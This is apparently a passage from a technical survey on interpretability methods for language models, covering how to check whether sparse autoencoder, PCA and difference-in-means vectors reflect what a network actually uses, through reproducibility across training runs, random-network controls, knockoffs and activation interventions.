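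Confounding is harder to detect, because both halves of the data contain it. If polite texts are longer and no others can be collected, a classifier is somewhat safer than the difference in means. In the confounded version of the politeness example, without any leak, the difference in means was 45° from the politeness direction, but the best classifier was less than 2° away, because length is a very unreliable sign of politeness. This protection disappears when the confound is a more reliable sign than the concept itself.

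An SAE is most useful here for finding out what a vector contains. One can find the latents whose activations differ most between the two groups, remove any that represent the confound, and compare the new vector with the old one. For detection, a single latent chosen with labels is nearly as good as a dense vector and much easier to explain, though absorption can make it miss some cases. For steering, latents with high output scores are worth trying alongside the difference in means. If the aim is only to make a model write about a topic, prompting is simpler and still works better.

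## Checking that the vectors belong to the model

PCA, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and differences in means all return vectors whether or not the network uses them, and a good fit doesn't show that it does. The easiest checks are reading examples and testing descriptions on new text. Repeating the training and running it on a network with random weights take much more compute. Changing the activations takes little compute for a single vector and gives the most direct evidence of what the network does with it, but this check is the hardest to design well.

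### Reading examples

Most people start by reading the texts on which a latent is most active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this defines the latent by a set of inputs rather than by a direction. In the paper's example, a latent is activated by every picture of a tiger, but also by every picture of a car. Someone who tests the latent only on tigers will find that it never misses one, and has to look at what else activates it to see that it doesn't mean "tiger".

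A latent's strongest activations, like a neuron's, can be unrepresentative, so it helps to also read a random sample of the tokens on which it fires. If 20 randomly chosen tokens all fit a description such as "baseball", we can be 95% confident that at most about 14% of the latent's firings are about something else. Detecting absorption requires a separate set of texts about baseball, because both samples contain only tokens on which the latent fires.

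### Predicting new activations

People easily see patterns in examples they have already read, so the next check is whether the description predicts activations on new text. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by correlating the predicted activations with the actual ones. Two newer tests take less compute. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and picks out the texts that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent.

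Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the detection test on two SAEs with 32,768 latents each. They used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per latent. The average score was 0.72, and half the latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

A test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts makes a description look more precise than it is. Suppose the description picks out 80% of active texts and wrongly picks out 20% of inactive ones. In the test, 80% of the texts it picks out are active. If the latent fires on only 1% of ordinary texts, the share among those texts is about 4%. The inactive texts may also be too easy to rule out. "Sport" would score well as a description of a baseball latent unless some inactive texts were about cricket or football.

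### Repeating the training

If a vector reflects something definite in the network, another SAE training run should find it too. SAE latents come in no particular order, so comparing two runs requires matching their latents first. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

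By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Random vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.04, so a similarity of 0.7 can't plausibly arise by chance. But the requirement isn't strict, because it allows an angle of about 45°, at which half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector.

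In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears across runs. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares the main setup with two other kinds of SAE of the same width.

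| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an L1 penalty, and less agreement in wider SAEs and at higher values of K. (A dominant first principal component is one cause of disagreement, but Delisle and Tan found that plenty remains after removing it.)

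The vectors also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction and accuracy at recognising a concept from one latent both came close to the reference with much less data, so good results on these measures don't show that the individual vectors have settled.

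More data doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. This fits a theorem from Ghosh and colleagues that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data eventually finds the same vectors as one trained on all of it. They assume that training reaches the best solution and that only one dictionary is best. If several are equally good, SAEs may still learn different ones, however much data they are trained on.

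### What disagreement means

A latent that appears in only one run isn't necessarily a mistake. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. The other SAE may have used its limited number of latents for something else. Widely shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were still easy to describe.

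Unstable latents also seem to matter less. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, they fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

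The space that the unstable latents span recurs across runs more reliably than the latents themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions among one run's unstable latents and used them to reconstruct another run's. This worked almost as well as using the other run's own directions, so two runs may describe the same part of activation space with different axes.

They built an artificial example to show how this can happen. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and the other 20 lying in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any sum of features from the plane also lies in the plane, and many different sets of vectors can reconstruct it.

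The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial example, because the unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. This seems right for a dictionary as a whole, but what to conclude about an individual vector depends on how the runs disagree. If other runs span the same small subspace with different vectors, the subspace is a better unit to interpret than any one of them. If a clear, useful latent is missing from other runs, a wider dictionary or a combination of several runs may help. Gerasimov and colleagues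 pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was much more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations about as well.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a vector is right, either. In the earlier example of feature hedging, every successful run would find the same mixture of "car" and "taxi", because the bias comes from the training objective, not the random start.

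### Random networks as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of what SAEs find in a trained network should give a much lower score on a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network), and in another they randomised those too. They also tested the models' weights from before training.

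As another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared. This should make descriptions of latents useless.

Descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE were scored with the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also often similar for trained and random networks. Their description scores differed more in the smallest models, so the measures have some use there.

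One explanation is that the sparsity comes from the text. Each token is one of many possible tokens, and a random network still gives the same token similar activations in different texts. A latent that fires on the word "the" is easy to find and easy to describe, even if no training has taken place. The algebra is simple for a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix W. If the input activations are A = ZD, the output is

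AW = Z(DW)

The dictionary changes, but the codes Z are exactly as sparse as before. Real layers also apply non-linear functions, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that these can preserve or even increase the sparsity.

A measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did separate trained networks from random ones. If πᵥ is token v's share of the latent's total activation, the *token entropy* is

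−Σᵥ πᵥ log πᵥ

Entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token and about 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it tended to stay low. But high entropy isn't enough to make a latent convincing, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. The latent also needs a description that predicts when it fires.

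Repeating the SAE training also distinguished trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of features that recurred across runs fell sharply, although the features' descriptions could still score highly.

Heap and colleagues' results rule out using a high average description score as evidence of learned features. Anyone who reports such a score should also report it for a randomised copy of the network. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. They mention an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

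### Knockoffs and false discoveries

If none of the 32,768 latents in an SAE were related to sentiment, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still select about 1,600 of them by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but contain no extra information about the label.

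The procedure is to train a classifier with an L1 penalty on the latents and their copies together. Each latent then gets the score

Wⱼ = |weight on latent j| − |weight on its copy|

If a latent adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure picks the lowest threshold t at which

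(1 + the number of scores at or below −t) / (the number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries, on average.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and q = 0.1. The procedure selected 129 latents, with a threshold of 0.158. For the inequality to hold, at most 11 latents could have scored −0.158 or below.

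The guarantee depends on making the copies correctly. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but real SAE coefficients are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the 10% limit is only approximate.

Rejection by the procedure doesn't show that a latent is noise or a spurious correlation, although Enkhbayar describes the 383 rejected latents that way. A latent for legal citations could be a good feature but have nothing to do with film reviews. Two latents that carry the same information about sentiment may also both miss the threshold. And a latent can pass because it is associated with the label, even if the network never uses it. The method is useful for choosing latents related to a label, but it can't determine which latents are real.

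### Measuring sparsity itself

Before SAEs became common, it was less clear that activations were sparse combinations of vectors. In 2023, the usual evidence was that people could describe the vectors they found. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a more direct measure.

Counting the non-zero coefficients was unreliable, because tiny coefficients count as much as large ones. The replacement measure divides the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest coefficient. For the code (5, 0, 1), this gives 1.2, whereas counting gives 2. The preferred version adds a penalty for whatever the code fails to reconstruct. On artificial data, this version was close to the true number of active features up to about 20, but levelled off above that.

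They then applied the measure to the token embeddings of several small language models. The values were far lower than for Gaussian data, which suggests sparse structure. In four BERT models, the first and last layers were the sparsest. They warn that the measure may fail if there are far more features than dimensions, because the activations then start to look Gaussian.

The random-network results make this evidence less convincing than it was in 2023. Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of a small random network were fairly easy to code sparsely even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. Scoring better than a Gaussian therefore shows that a sparse code suits the activations, but not that training is the reason.

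### Structure in the data or in the model

A more basic objection applies to any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation. Activations inherit statistical patterns from the data, including patterns the network doesn't use. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers (x, y) on a complicated curve, but the network processes x and y separately. The activations will also follow a curve, and an SAE may divide it into many latents that are easy to describe, even though none of the network's computations depend on the curve.

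The direction the network uses may also fail to stand out. Suppose a layer calculates |x| with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them together. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, PC1 is the difference between the neurons, which equals x and accounts for 80% of the variance. The next layer uses only their sum, which is PC2. An SAE would probably return the two neurons, because only one of them is active at a time, and neither represents |x| on its own.

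Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations, such as the earlier "red triangle", even if later layers read colour and shape separately. But if a picture contained three colours and three shapes in every combination, it would take nine coefficients to describe with combined latents and only six with separate ones, so sparsity would favour the separate ones. The choice depends on how many properties occur together, not on how the network uses them.

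Latents can be useful even if they divide things differently from the network. Someone who wants to know whether a picture contains something red can add up the "red triangle" and "red square" latents. The network doesn't compute in English words, so a translation into concepts that people understand is valuable. But the original neurons also contain all of this information, and the point of decomposing them was to avoid having to work out the network's variables afterwards.

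One can also change the activations along a vector and see whether the output changes. This can expose structure that the network ignores, such as the curve. It is worse at distinguishing the right vector from a nearby one, because a vector 17° away from the right direction still produces 96% of the intended change along that direction.

The objection seems strong against treating an SAE's latents as the network's own variables, but it is much weaker against using a latent as a detector, which only has to respond to the right inputs.

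Information from later layers can help find the directions that the model uses. In the |x| example, the gradient of the next layer's output with respect to the two neurons is (1, 1) for every input. This is the direction that the next layer uses, and uncentred PCA on the gradients would return it. The next layer's weights are also (1, 1), so one could find the direction from the weights without any data.

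Larger networks are harder to check. Gradients usually vary between inputs and describe only the effect of small changes. Weights show which directions can affect a layer's output but not which inputs occur in practice, so labelling the directions still requires data. Some newer methods train an SAE to preserve the network's output, or train a *transcoder*, which uses sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input. These methods use more information about the network but don't fully solve the problem, because a transcoder can still divide the curve into pieces even if the layer only rotates it.

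### Changing the activations

The usual intervention is to remove a vector's contribution or add more of it, and measure how the output changes. A large change to the activations in almost any direction will disrupt a network, so one also needs to compare the vector's effect with that of random directions at the same strength, and to check that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

A preliminary experiment from 2026 compared how sensitive networks are to small changes in their activations along different kinds of direction. It was based on the idea that a network in superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference between features. A small push in a random direction should therefore fade in later layers, while a push along a real feature should not.

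The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They calculated a difference in means for each of three pairs (English and Mandarin, two programming languages, and male and female), using 30 matching prompts on each side. They then rotated the last token's activation in an early layer towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. For comparison, they did the same with ten SAE latents that were strongly active on the prompt, and with random directions taken from differences between activations on unrelated texts.

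Rotating the activation towards a difference in means changed the later layer at much smaller angles than rotating it towards an SAE direction. In most cases, the SAE directions behaved much like the random ones. The result held when the researchers added a vector instead of rotating the activation, when they measured the change in the model's predictions, and when they started from a later layer. In Qwen, a rotation of about 20° towards Mandarin also had the strongest effect on the text, and about 80% of the output tokens were in Mandarin.

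This fits the steering results in *AxBench*, but it doesn't show that the SAE vectors are wrong. Switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every word the model might write next, so we should expect a large response. A latent for a narrow concept might have only a small effect even if its vector is exactly right. The difference in means may also combine many features that the SAE represents separately. The researchers also tried latents that respond to Mandarin and got similar results, but they tried only one at a time. A fairer comparison would match the concepts as well as the strength of the push. The experiment is a promising way to test directions, but it has covered only three contrasts so far, which is too few to judge SAEs.

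### Using the same checks on PCA

Most of these checks apply to PCA with small changes.

| Check | What changes for PCA |
|---|---|
| Reading examples | Read both ends of each component |
| Predicting activations | Describe and test each end separately |
| Repeating the training | Use new data instead of new seeds |
| Random network | Nothing |
| Knockoffs | Test the scores instead of the SAE coefficients |
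| Measuring sparsity | Not useful, because PCA's codes aren't sparse |
| Gradients and weights | Nothing |
| Changing the activations | Test both signs |

Exact PCA gives the same answer every time on the same data, so agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that the components are stable. One can test stability by splitting the inputs in half, running PCA on each half and comparing the components, ignoring their signs. If two components have nearly equal variances, it is better to compare the subspaces they span. The overlap is the fraction of the total squared length of the first k components from one half that lies in the space spanned by the first k from the other half. In a layer with d dimensions, a random subspace would give an overlap of k/d on average. For 50 components in 768 dimensions, that is about 7%, so an overlap of 90% would be strong evidence that the subspace is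 stable, even if none of its individual axes are.
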